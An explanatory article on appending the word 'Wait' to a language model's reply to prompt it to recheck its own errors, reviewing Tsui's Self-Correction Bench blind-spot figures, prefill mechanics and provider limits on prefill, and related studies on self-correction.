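# Inserting "Wait" to make a language model recheck its own answer

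## What inserting "Wait" means and how it is done

Inserting "Wait" is a technique for making a language model recheck text it has just written. Whoever runs the model adds the word to the end of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Many models then go back and change a mistake in the preceding step, when they would otherwise have stopped or built on it. The technique needs no training and no second model.

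Inserting "Wait" addresses a problem in which a model can fail to correct an error in its own reply, even though it corrects the same error in a user's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) asked a model for the answer to 1 + 1 and wrote the start of the model's reply himself, "The answer is 3." The model ended its turn without adding anything. When Tsui moved the same sentence into the user's message, right after the question, the model replied that 3 was not correct and that the answer is 2.

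The model can evidently add 1 and 1. The two runs differ in where the sentence appears in the conversation. An error in the model's own turn is an internal error, and the same error in the user's turn is an external error. In both runs the 3 was also a planted error, meaning that Tsui wrote it rather than the model. Tsui reports that appending "Wait" to the internal error cuts the gap between the two cases by an average of 89.3% across a benchmark of such pairs.

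### How a model writes a reply

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In symbols, the token at position t comes from the distribution P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}). Ordinary generation doesn't delete tokens, so a wrong token affects the probabilities of all later ones, and the model can correct it only by writing more.

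A conversation reaches the model as one long string. A chat template, a fixed format that the developer uses in training, divides the string into turns and starts each with a marker that gives its role. The roles are usually "user" and "assistant", though Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* uses "model" instead of "assistant". A special end-of-turn token closes the reply. The model generates this token the same way as any other, and the software stops generation when it appears. Anthropic's interface then returns the stop reason "end_turn".

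In the 1 + 1 example, the model stopped after "The answer is 3." because the end-of-turn token was the most probable next token. Tsui ran the models at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. The model therefore ends its turn every time the end-of-turn token is even slightly more likely than any other single token, however much total probability is spread across words that would have reopened the question. Adding "Wait" changes the text that the next token depends on, but not the model's weights. The model now picks from P(x | question, error, "Wait") instead of P(x | question, error).

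A prefill is text that an operator places at the start of the model's turn for the model to continue. According to *Create a Message*, the reference page for Anthropic's main programming interface, if the last message in a request has the assistant role, the response continues directly from that message. The page's example is a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, with a prefill that ends in an open bracket so that the model's next token is likely to be the letter of an option. An error planted in the model's turn and the "Wait" added after it are both prefills.

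Developers train an ordinary instruction-tuned model on example conversations to follow requests, and it typically starts its answer at once. They train a reasoning model to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, often in a separate section that the provider hides from the user. Reasoning models write "Wait" unprompted. Tsui found that for several of them, the most frequent first token after an internal error was a correction marker, a word such as "Wait", "But" or "However" that often opens a revision. This gave him the idea of supplying the word by hand to models that do not produce it.

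### Commitment to an earlier error

After writing a wrong statement, a model tends to stay consistent with it in later text, even when it would reject the statement if asked about it separately. This pattern can be called "commitment", but the word describes only the text and does not imply that the model holds a belief or minds being inconsistent.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, described the pattern and called it hallucination snowballing. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, another whether a given US state ever had a senator who attended a given college, and the last whether a list of one-way flights connects two cities. They put the questions to the early 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4 gave "Yes" or "No" as its first token, before any working,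 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.40% of the time.

The researchers' explanation has two parts. Questions like these take a sequence of computations that the model cannot fit into the production of a single token, so the opening word is often wrong. That word then stays in the context, and an explanation that coheres with it has to contain something false. GPT-4, for instance, denied that 9677 is prime and offered the factorisation 13 × 745. (The product is 9685.)

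Next they took the false claims out of the explanations and asked the same model about each one in a new session, for example whether a number is divisible by 3. ChatGPT recognised 67.37% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87.03%. These rates matter more than the first-round accuracy, which was very low (39.87% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4) but is hard to interpret because every question within a set has the same right answer. All the numbers are prime, and none of the senators or routes exists. A habit of starting answers with the wrong word would be enough to make a model fail nearly a whole set.

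The recognition rates should also be interpreted with care, because the question in the new session isolates the false step and is therefore easier than the one the model first got wrong. Tsui's comparison is stricter in this respect, since he keeps the wording of the error identical and changes only where it appears.

When Zhang and colleagues asked for the reasoning first, by adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the errors on senators disappeared, and error rates fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But about 95% of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong contained a snowballed claim, which now followed an error partway through the reasoning. Sampling at higher temperatures made little difference. In a few cases GPT-4 acknowledged its mistake and revised the answer. The researchers suggested encouraging this by training on examples in which a phrase like "Sorry,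 that was incorrect" follows a wrong solution. Inserting "Wait" is meant to prompt a similar correction without that training.

### The procedure step by step

Suppose a model's entire turn in response to the question about 1 + 1 is the sentence "The answer is 3." and the end-of-turn token. The operator then proceeds as follows.

1. Take the text of the reply and remove the end-of-turn token. The turn is now open again and reads "The answer is 3."
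2. Append the word. The turn reads "The answer is 3. Wait"
3. Send the whole conversation back to the model with this open turn at the end, and resume generation. A successful continuation might complete the turn as "The answer is 3. Wait, 1 + 1 is 2, so the correct answer is 2."
4. Let the model write until it generates an end-of-turn token of its own, or until it reaches a limit on length.
5. Read the final answer from the end of the turn. The turn now contains two answers, and a program that picks out the first number it finds will report 3.

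In an experiment with planted errors, the removal in step 1 is unnecessary because the researcher writes the erroneous text and never closes the turn. With live output, this step goes wrong most easily. Software that formats conversations normally treats every assistant message in the history as complete and adds an end-of-turn token after it. If it adds one after "Wait", the model begins a new turn, so the operator has to explicitly set the software to leave the last message open. Repeating a result also requires the exact string, including spaces and line breaks, because "Wait" after a space and "Wait" on a new line can be different sequences of tokens.

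The procedure does not test whether the answer was wrong. Someone running it on live output usually does not know whether an answer is correct, so they add "Wait" after correct answers too.

### Four places for a break

Where "Wait" is inserted matters, because each position changes something besides giving the model more room to write. Descriptions of the technique often call this "a pause", as if the position made no difference.

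**After a reasoning step.** The operator interrupts a solution partway, for example at the end of a line of working, and adds "Wait" before the model has stated any answer. The model was going to continue anyway, so there is usually no end-of-turn token to remove, and "Wait" replaces whatever the next step would have been. The operator also chooses which line to interrupt. Adding "Wait" directly after a faulty line is in effect a hint that something is wrong there, and the operator can give that hint only by knowing where the error is. Researchers who planted the error know this, but an automatic system that checks a model's live output would have to interrupt after every line, at fixed intervals, or when some other signal triggers it.

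When "Wait" is inserted after a stated answer, as in the 1 + 1 case, the operator keeps the model from stopping and also supplies a word that suggests a revision. An improvement could come from either change. Any added word would force the model to keep writing, including a neutral one such as "Next" that doesn't suggest a mistake. A fair test therefore needs to compare "Wait" with a neutral word as well as with no insertion.

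A reasoning model ends its reasoning with a special marker and then writes the answer for the user. The operator can suppress that marker and insert "Wait" in its place to keep the model reasoning. This is the usual form of budget forcing. Tsui cites 2025 work by Muennighoff and colleagues, who appended "Wait" to get longer reasoning from models they had fine-tuned. The insertion adds computation before the model has given the user any answer, so a better result may come from the extra reasoning in general rather than from rechecking a particular step. The operator must also be able to write into the reasoning. This is straightforward with a model whose weights are public, because the reasoning is ordinary text on the operator's own machine, but generally not with a hosted model that hides its reasoning.

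The operator can leave the model's turn closed and send "Wait", or "Wait, is that right?", **in a new user message**. This works with every chatbot, and most people would try it first, but it is a different intervention because the word comes from the user and the model starts a new turn instead of continuing an old one. The message can also sound like doubt, since people who write "Wait" after an answer are often about to object to it, and a model may give up a correct answer in response.

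Sending "Wait" in a new user message after a wrong answer does not create an external error like the one in the 1 + 1 example, because the wrong answer is still in the assistant's turn. To make it an external error, the operator has to copy the answer into the user's message and ask about it there. As Tsui points out about his own design, this changes both the role marker over the error and the error's position relative to the start of the model's new turn at once.

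### Who can insert text into the model's turn

Anyone can insert "Wait" in a new user message. The other three positions require control of the model's turn, and whether an operator has that control depends on the model and the provider.

With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the operator can write any part of the conversation because it is all one string. Tsui applied each model's chat template himself and sent the result to a hosting company's completion interface, which takes raw text and continues it. Some serving software also has a setting that makes the model continue the last assistant message as if it were unfinished.

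Tsui left out most closed models because their providers did not support prefill. He gives results for only two, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, which did accept it. The largest providers have since stopped supporting prefill on their newer models.

Anthropic ended prefill on the last assistant turn with its Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview. These models return an error if a request prefills that turn, while earlier ones still accept it, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. Anthropic says newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary. The error message, listed in Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, includes the sentence "The conversation must end with a user message". The rule also covers all later Claude models. As of December 2026, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 still accept prefill, and Opus 4.5 will be retired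 on January 22, 2027. An older Anthropic guide restricts prefill to requests without extended thinking, so the operator has to turn that mode off on both models.

The one narrow exception is that when a Claude model declines a request partway through its reply, the operator can receive a token that permits a single prefill on a substitute model. But the prefill must be the partial reply that the first model had already produced, so the operator cannot add a word to it.

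Anthropic also requires an operator who sends a conversation back to return the latest thinking blocks, which hold the model's reasoning, unchanged. According to Anthropic, the request fails if the operator has edited, reordered or reconstructed them. From Claude 5.1 on, a further check normally ties each block to the conversation before it. Nobody outside the company can therefore add "Wait" to the end of such a model's hidden reasoning and have the model resume there.

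Google has adopted the same rule for the end of a request. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and all future Gemini releases, Google returns an error if the last non-empty turn belongs to the model. The migration checklist in Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the instruction to remove prefilled model turns. The rule therefore also covers Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on October 13, 2026. Gemini 4 models can resume a very long output if the operator returns an opaque token with the original request, but Google tells developers not to append any of the model's partial text.

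The evidence for OpenAI is weaker because it comes from users on the company's forum, not from official documentation. In a 2024 thread, *OpenAI Raw Prompting/Response Prefixing*, a user who needed prefill for a benchmark learned that the chat models did not support it and that only an older completion format did, with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as its latest model. In an undated thread, *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, someone wanted to stop a model mid-reply, insert a few characters and let it continue, which is what inserting "Wait" requires. The answer was that OpenAI's interface always starts a new assistant message, which may continue the old text or repeat it, depending on the model and the context.

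### What remains possible without prefill

An operator who cannot write in the model's turn can prompt the model to recheck its answer in several other ways, but none of them is equivalent to inserting "Wait".

One option is to ask for a continuation in the user's message. For replies that broke off, Anthropic recommends telling the model that its previous response was interrupted, quoting the end of it and asking the model to carry on from there. An operator could add "Wait" to the quoted text. But the quotation would be in the user's turn, so any effect could come from the word itself or from its being in a user message. The model also may not continue from where it stopped. The person in the undated OpenAI thread tried a plain "Continue" as a user message and reported that the model sometimes started again from the beginning.

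A simpler method is to instruct the model in advance to check its work. Anthropic suggests a line such as "Before you finish, verify your answer against [test criteria]" and states that this catches errors reliably, especially in coding and mathematics, but gives no figures. Unlike "Wait", the instruction comes before the model has written anything, so it can influence the whole reply but does not interrupt the text just after an error. Anthropic advises removing such lines for Claude Opus 5, which checks its work without them and tends to check too much with them.

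The third substitute is a separate request. The operator has the model write a draft, review it against stated criteria in a second call, and revise it in a third. Anthropic describes this as the most common way of chaining prompts and says it lets the operator log and evaluate each stage. If the review call contains only the task and the draft, with the draft in the user's turn, the model checks the draft in a fresh context, which is closer to Tsui's external-error case than to inserting "Wait".

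Tsui's main results concern ordinary instruction-tuned models with public weights. Outside researchers cannot run his experiment in its original form on several of the newest Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, because reasoning is always on and prefill is unavailable. A product built on one of these models can still use a self-check or a review, but the 89.3% figure is not evidence that either works.

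### Correcting, judging and rating

Claims about whether a model can "check itself" often conflate tasks with different inputs and different measures of success. Inserting "Wait" directly serves only one of these tasks, correcting an error while the model is still writing. The model's unfinished turn contains a mistake, and the model has to continue from there to a better ending. Tsui counts a trial as a success if the model reaches the correct final answer despite the error, so a model that writes "Wait, that is wrong" and then miscalculates again gets no credit for noticing the problem.

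To check a finished answer, a model has to judge whether it is right, not produce a new one. This ability can be measured by the share of wrong answers the model rejects and the share of right answers it accepts, and a model can do well on both without being able to solve the problem itself. Zhang and colleagues tested something similar when they asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 about single claims in a new session. But their recognition rates cover only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. The rates therefore do not show how often a model would have accepted a true claim.

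Rating one's own action is a different case because there is often no single correct rating. For instance, an operator might ask a coding agent that has just changed a file or run a command to rate how risky the action was or how good the result is, perhaps from 1 to 10. The concern is that the model may rate an action more favorably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Inserting "Wait" after the rating may well change the number, but the new number is not necessarily less biased. To check whether it is, the operator needs an outside standard, such as ratings of the same action when the conversation attributes it to somebody else.

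## The measured effect on planted errors

The 89.3% figure comes from Self-Correction Bench, a benchmark of 2,047 questions that Tsui first posted in July 2025 and has revised since. Each question comes with a wrong answer or faulty working, which every model sees once as an internal error and once as an external one. Tsui deliberately didn't ask the models to check anything in either case, since the request itself could affect the result.

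The experiment uses planted errors because natural ones are hard to study. A capable model seldom gets an easy question wrong, so natural errors would be few, and they would differ from model to model. With planted errors, every model is tested on the same text.

For each model and dataset, Tsui then calculates the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after internal errors ÷ accuracy after the identical external errors)

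A model that reaches the right answer in 80% of external trials and 20% of internal ones has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A blind spot of 100% means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn, although it sometimes recovers from the same error in the user's message. A blind spot of 0 means the error's position makes no difference, and a negative value means the model does better when the error is in its own turn. When external accuracy is zero, the ratio is undefined and Tsui sets the blind spot to 0. Dividing by external accuracy is meant to cancel out differences in knowledge. If a model lacks the mathematics for half of the problems, both accuracies should fall by about half and the ratio should stay the same.

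### The three datasets

SCLI5, short for "Self-correct Like I am 5", has 286 questions easy enough to answer without working. Forty ask for a number plus or minus one, 104 ask for the next or previous letter of the alphabet, and 142 ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller. A program generated the wrong answers, which are either one place off from the right answer or the wrong number of the pair. For "What letter comes after A?", for example, the planted text is "The answer is C."

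Half of SCLI5 consists of number comparisons, which have only two possible answers. A model that switches to the other number after "Wait" gets full credit on these, whether or not it has rechecked anything. High scores on SCLI5 are therefore weak evidence of rechecking.

GSM8K-SC has 1,313 items and builds on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems that take several steps. Tsui had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write faulty working of three kinds: misunderstandings of the problem, wrong plans, and slips in carrying out a sound plan. Suppose a teacher buys 3 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 10. Reading the 10 as the number of pens the teacher keeps would be a misunderstanding, adding 3 and 12 would be a wrong plan, and writing 3 × 12 = 38 would be a slip. To make sure that each error spoils the result, Tsui had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash follow the faulty working through to an answer.

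The hardest set, PRM800K-SC, has 448 items from PRM800K, a collection of solutions to competition-style mathematics problems with a label on each step. Tsui chose solutions that ended in a wrong answer. This set's errors are the most realistic of the three because a language model made them while trying to solve the problems, though that model was not the one being tested.

In one item, the model must count the ways 5 Democrats, 5 Republicans and 1 Independent can sit around a circular table if each party sits together and rotations count as the same seating. The planted solution correctly uses 2 orders for the parties, but it wrongly halves the number of orders within each five-member party to 5!/2 = 60, which gives 2 × 60 × 60 = 7,200. Each of those parties has 5! = 120 orders, so the correct answer is 2 × 120 × 120 = 28,800. To recover, the model has to find one bad step in otherwise sound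 working, and "Wait" doesn't point to that step because it comes at the end of the planted text.

### Models, settings and scoring

Tsui tested 14 open-weight models released in 2024 and the first half of 2025. Seven are from Alibaba's Qwen family, four are from Meta's Llama family, and the others are DeepSeek-V3-0324, Microsoft's phi-4 and Mistral Small. He calls all 14 "non-reasoning", although the four Qwen3 models can also write long reasoning before they answer. He ran those four with that mode off.

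Each model ran at temperature 0 and could write at most 1,024 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the model had reached the correct answer, which it was given. This is far easier than judging a solution without the answer. Tsui also reviewed 100 samples from each dataset by hand.

The judge's instructions differ slightly between the two conditions. After an internal error, the model must have "finally provided" the correct answer, but after an external error, its reply only has to contain it. A reply that mentions the right number and then settles on another could therefore pass in the external condition. If that happened often, it would raise external accuracy and make the blind spot look bigger than it is, though the effect is probably small for questions with a single short answer.

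### Rebuilding the headline figures

Tsui reports an average blind spot of 64.5% and a reduction of 89.3% after inserting "Wait", both in the paper and in the abstract listed for the NeurIPS conference. The last two columns below apply his formula to his accuracies averaged over the 14 models, and the results approximately match both numbers.

| Dataset | Internal error | External error | Internal error plus "Wait" | Blind spot without "Wait" | Blind spot with "Wait" |
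|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% | 45.2% | −5.2% |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% | 79.2% | 9.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% | 67.7% | 18.7% |
| Mean of the three | 29.4% | 80.4% | 75.2% | 64.0% | 7.7% |

On GSM8K-SC, the blind spot is 1 − 0.183/0.881 = 0.792 without "Wait" and 1 − 0.796/0.881 = 0.096 with it. Over the three datasets, the mean blind spot falls from 64.0% to 7.7%, a relative fall of (64.0 − 7.7)/64.0, or about 88%. This is slightly below Tsui's 89.3%, probably because Tsui averages over individual models as well as datasets, and an average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

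The mean weights each dataset equally, although GSM8K-SC has more than four times as many items as SCLI5. When weighted by items, the blind spot falls from 72% to 9%. This weighting changes the starting point more than the relative reduction, which is again about 88%.

### What the 89.3% measures

The 89.3% is the relative fall of a ratio, not the share of errors that "Wait" fixes, and Tsui's wording doesn't always make this clear. His introduction calls the 64.5% a "failure rate", but it measures how far the models' accuracy on internal errors fell short of their accuracy on external errors. The models failed to reach the right answer after 70.6% of internal errors, averaged over the three datasets.

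The same table lets us estimate the share of failures that "Wait" turns into successes. On SCLI5, it raised accuracy from 49.9% to 95.7%, removing 45.8 of the 50.1 points of failure, or 91%. The equivalent figures are 75% on GSM8K-SC and 38% on PRM800K-SC. These are net figures, since "Wait" may also have turned a few right answers wrong. About half of the PRM800K-SC trials still fail with "Wait". Most of these remaining failures aren't a blind spot in Tsui's sense, because the models also missed 38% of these problems when the error was in the user's message.

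The average also hides a difference between easy and hard errors. On SCLI5, the models did better after "Wait" than with external errors, so the blind spot there is negative and offsets part of the remaining blind spot on the other two datasets. Without SCLI5, the blind spot falls from 73% to 14%, a reduction of 81%. The reduction is large on every dataset but smallest, at 72%, on PRM800K-SC, whose errors are most like those a model makes in actual use.

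None of these percentages says how much "Wait" would add to a model's overall accuracy, because in the benchmark every trial begins with an error. Tsui's own framework shows what is missing. He writes the probability of a correct answer as a sum over possible error states e, including the state of no error:

P(correct) = Σ P(e) × P(correct | e)

The benchmark estimates how often a model recovers from errors that Tsui supplied, but not how often it makes errors of its own. Suppose a model makes an error in 10% of its answers and recovers from errors at the average rates in the table. Raising recovery from 29.4% to 75.2% would then add 0.10 × 45.8, or about 4.6 percentage points, to overall accuracy. This assumes that the model's own errors are as easy to correct as the planted ones and that "Wait" does no harm to the other 90% of answers.

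### Differences between models

On PRM800K-SC, Tsui gives the accuracy of every model with and without "Wait". The blind spots below follow from those accuracies.

| Model | Internal error | External error | Internal error plus "Wait" | Blind spot without "Wait" | Blind spot with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 9.2% | 71.4% | 32.8% | 87% | 54% |
| Qwen2-7B | 5.8% | 65.8% | 32.4% | 91% | 51% |
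| Mistral Small 24B | 1.6% | 49.6% | 27.0% | 97% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.3% | 75.4% | 52.7% | 89% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.4% | 61.2% | 43.8% | 75% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.1% | 57.6% | 44.2% | 76% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.4% | 77.9% | 68.3% | 75% | 12% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 34.8% | 78.6% | 70.5% | 56% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26.3% | 58.0% | 54.5% | 55% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.5% | 71.0% | 67.0% | 36% | 6% |
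| Qwen3-14B | 25.4% | 70.5% | 69.6% | 64% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 47.5% | 77.5% | 77.2% | 39% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 18.1% | 19.4% | 89% | −7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6% | 35.9% | 46.0% | 31% | −28% |

Inserting "Wait" raised accuracy in all 14 models, by 17 to 49 percentage points. These gains are well outside the margin of error, since Tsui's 95% confidence intervals for accuracy without "Wait" extend at most about 5 points either side of the estimate.

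The blind spot that remains after adding "Wait" varies widely between models. It is 54% for Phi-4 and 1% for Qwen3-14B, although the two models solve about the same share of problems when the error is external. Phi-4 seems to struggle only with the harder errors. Its average accuracy with "Wait" is 70.4% over all three datasets, which implies about 89% on the two easier ones. Model size doesn't reliably predict the remaining blind spot, which is much larger for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen3-14B.

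The bottom rows show why the ratio needs to be read together with the accuracies. Llama 3.1 8B still gets four problems in five wrong after "Wait", but it does just as badly when the error is external, so Tsui's measure shows no blind spot. Llama 3.3 70B solved more problems after "Wait" than it did with the error in the user's message. Its external accuracy is therefore not the limit of what it can solve, which weakens the idea that the formula cleanly separates knowledge from the failure to use it. A model may also have done poorly in the external condition because the user's message contained a question and a wrong solution but no request, so the model had to guess what to do.

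The four Qwen3 models, the ones that also have a reasoning mode, each gained more from "Wait" than any of the other ten. Their average accuracy rose 43 points, from 22% to 65%, while the others' rose 25 points, from 19% to 44%. The results for the other ten are the better guide for an operator whose model has had no reasoning training. The comparison uses one dataset and small groups of models, and the Qwen3 models all come from one developer, so it doesn't show that reasoning training caused the difference.

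Tsui finds that models which recover well on one dataset tend to recover well on the others, and he interprets this as a general limitation in correcting errors. Qwen3-14B is one of the exceptions. Without "Wait", it recovered from 0.4% of the trivial SCLI5 errors but from 25.4% of the errors in competition-style problems.

### "But" and "However"

Tsui repeated the experiment with two other correction markers in place of "Wait". The figures are again accuracies averaged over the models.

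| Text after the internal error | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

All three words help on every dataset, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular word. By the same calculation as before, "But" reduces the mean blind spot by 69% and "However" by 67%. "Wait" has the clearest advantage on GSM8K-SC, more than 18 points over either alternative. Tsui's explanation is that "Wait" signals a re-evaluation, while "But" and "However" sometimes just introduce contrasting information. That fits ordinary usage, since a solution can continue with "However, the teacher also gave away 10 pens" without questioning anything before it.

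The comparison doesn't include a neutral filler such as "Next", so part of the gain may come from making the model keep writing. This matters most for SCLI5, where the planted text is already a complete answer.

### Errors in a stated answer

Tsui's main results on GSM8K-SC and PRM800K-SC are for errors in the working, before the model's turn gives a final answer. The working may already contain the wrong result, like the 7,200 in the seating problem, but not yet present it as the answer. Tsui chose this point because models backtrack more often there.

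In the first version of the paper, he also reports that the average blind spot is much higher once the turn has stated an answer. He compares this to the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found. An operator who adds "Wait" to finished replies faces this harder case, which the 89.3% figure does not cover on the two reasoning datasets.

### Closed models and other kinds of task

Tsui also measured the blind spot in the two Claude models that accepted prefill, though without testing "Wait" on them.

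| Model | Dataset | Internal error | External error | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | SCLI5 | 69.2% | 82.2% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | GSM8K-SC | 32.8% | 88.4% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | PRM800K-SC | 8.0% | 38.2% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SCLI5 | 42.7% | 99.7% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GSM8K-SC | 65.5% | 97.4% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | PRM800K-SC | 57.6% | 87.7% | 34% |

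Sonnet 4, the stronger model, had the smaller blind spot on both reasoning datasets but the larger one on the trivial questions. On those questions, it corrected nearly all the errors in a user's message but fewer than half of the errors in its own turn. This evidence from two models, released in 2024 and 2025, suggests that more capable models don't necessarily avoid the problem.

Tsui tested four of the 14 models on two tasks from the BIG-Bench Mistake collection to see whether the blind spot exists outside arithmetic and mathematics. One task has 260 items on tracking shuffled objects, where a model must work out who holds what after a series of swaps. The other has 294 items on logical deduction, where a model infers the order of several things from clues.

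On object tracking, the models' blind spots ranged from 64% to 90%. Qwen3-14B recovered from 99.6% of the errors when they were in the user's message, but from only 9.6% when the same errors were in its own turn. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 93.1% and 12.7%. The blind spots were smaller on logical deduction, between 33% and 69%. These results extend the finding that models miss errors in their own turn, but the tests did not insert "Wait", so the size of its effect on such tasks is unknown. Tsui lists programming and common-sense reasoning among the areas that future work should add.

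### Checks on temperature and length

At temperature 0, even a slight preference for ending the turn makes the model end it, so Tsui repeated the internal condition at temperature 0.6, where the software sometimes picks less probable tokens. Average accuracy rose only slightly, from 49.9% to 51.4% on SCLI5, from 18.3% to 19.0% on GSM8K-SC and from 20.0% to 21.6% on PRM800K-SC. Some models with very low scores improved more, such as Mistral Small, which rose from 4.2% to 12.2% on SCLI5. The failure is clearly not an artefact of temperature 0, but the figures for 0.6 cover only internal errors without "Wait", so they don't show whether the word helps as much at that setting.

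The limit of 1,024 tokens may also cut off a long correction before the model finishes it. On PRM800K-SC, Tsui raised the limit to 4,096 tokens for all three conditions, and the averages again changed little. With "Wait", accuracy went from 50.4% to 51.9%, and the remaining blind spot stayed at about 19%.

DeepSeek-V3-0324 is an exception. With the longer limit, its accuracy on external errors rose from 77.5% to 93.8%, while its accuracy with "Wait" rose only from 77.2% to 82.1%. This leaves a blind spot of about 12%, which had appeared as 0% at the shorter limit because that limit cut off the model's replies to external errors. The blind spot stays at about zero for Qwen3-14B and at 53% for phi-4.

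### Independent evidence

Later papers often cite Tsui's two main numbers, but citing them doesn't confirm them. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which proposes a mathematical theory of how errors propagate through a model, cites 64.5% and 89.3% in its introduction as Tsui's findings. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) uses the blind spot as a reason to have models review their work in a separate session, and states that it does not measure the blind spot directly.

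*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) offers some experimental support for the gap. Models corrected more erroneous claims when the claims appeared to come from outside than when they appeared to be the models' own. Changing the apparent author helped more than prompting the model to distrust itself or repeating the claim within its own reasoning. The improvement was largest in standard instruction-tuned models, the same group in which Tsui found the blind spot. The test was small, with 30 items per setting, and it measured the effect of authorship, not how much "Wait" helps.

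Tsui has published his dataset and code, so anyone who can run an open-weight model can repeat the comparison and add the neutral filler missing from his table of markers.

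## The model's own errors, and correct answers that get changed

Every item in Self-Correction Bench contains an error, and the tested model made none of them. Both facts limit what an operator can learn from the results. Because the model is never given a correct answer to recheck, one that discarded its previous text whenever it met the word "Wait" could score as well as one that first checked whether anything was wrong. On live output, where most answers may be right, the same behavior would do harm by discarding correct answers.

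The planted errors also differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself. A model tends to make its own errors on questions where its knowledge or method is weak, so it may fail to correct them no matter where they appear in the conversation.

### A model's own errors, shown as a user's

In a revised version of his paper, Tsui added a test using models' own errors. He took wrong answers that three small models had written and left uncorrected, and returned each one in a user's message to the model that had written it. The answers come from two public collections. ProcessBench contains solutions to mathematics problems. RewardBench 2 covers several subjects, and he used only its answers to factual and mathematics questions.

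| Model | Source of the errors | Number of errors | Share corrected | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | ProcessBench | 198 | 6.1% | ±3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ProcessBench | 172 | 6.4% | ±3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ProcessBench | 274 | 9.9% | ±3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench 2, facts | 76 | 5.3% | ±5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2, facts | 130 | 10.8% | ±5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2, mathematics | 138 | 4.3% | ±3.4 |

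The two Qwen models correct other models' errors far more often than their own. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 57.6% of the external errors in PRM800K-SC, about nine times its rate on its own errors in ProcessBench. Part of the difference comes from problem difficulty. When OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the two hardest sources in ProcessBench, were excluded, the three models corrected between 10.5% and 12.5% of their own errors. The way the errors were selected probably matters more, because a sample of a model's own errors contains only questions it has already got wrong once, while PRM800K-SC includes many it might have solved easily.

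The blind-spot formula is not useful here because the sample contains only replies that the model finished without fixing its mistake. This selection sets accuracy after an internal error to 0%. For Qwen2.5-7B on ProcessBench, the formula gives 1 − 0/0.064, or 100%. It would also give 100% for a model that corrected 90% of the same errors when they appeared in a user's message.

Tsui therefore reports only the share corrected, which he calls a lower bound. A model that corrects its mistake in the user's message evidently had the knowledge to do so, but one that doesn't may either lack the knowledge or have it and fail to use it a second time. The test cannot separate these cases, so the models could have corrected at least 4% to 11% of their own errors, and possibly far more.

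Some of the corrections may not involve spotting the mistake. A model that solves a hard problem one time in ten could succeed on its second attempt by chance. Ruling this out would require knowing how often the models get these questions right when they answer them afresh, which Tsui does not report.

Even so, the results lower the gain an operator should expect from "Wait". At the benchmark's average recovery rates, a model that gets 10% of its answers wrong would gain about 4.6 percentage points. If "Wait" instead led the model to correct its own errors at the rates in the table above, the gain would be between 0.4 and 1.1 points, before subtracting any correct answers that became wrong.

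### "Wait" after a model's own errors

None of these figures involve "Wait", because Tsui added the word only after planted errors, including those in PRM800K-SC, which came from other language models. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also tests a single "Wait", this time in reasoning models, and again after an error that the researchers injected.

Budget forcing adds "Wait" to text the model wrote itself. But the change in overall accuracy is a net figure, the wrong answers that the word corrected minus the correct answers that it made wrong, so we can't tell from it how often the word repairs an error.

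The rates for external errors only roughly indicate what "Wait" would do, because the two conditions also gave different results on planted errors. An explicit request to check might also lead a model to correct more errors than either condition does.

Repair rates after such requests vary widely. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports correction rates of 68% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for a Claude model after three rounds of reflection, while a DeepSeek model stopped improving after the first round, at 20%. The paper suggests this is because stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. A model can often fix a calculation by going over it again, but to fix a wrong set-up it has to approach the problem differently. If this explanation is right, a repair rate measured on a weak model will overstate how much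 a stronger one gains.

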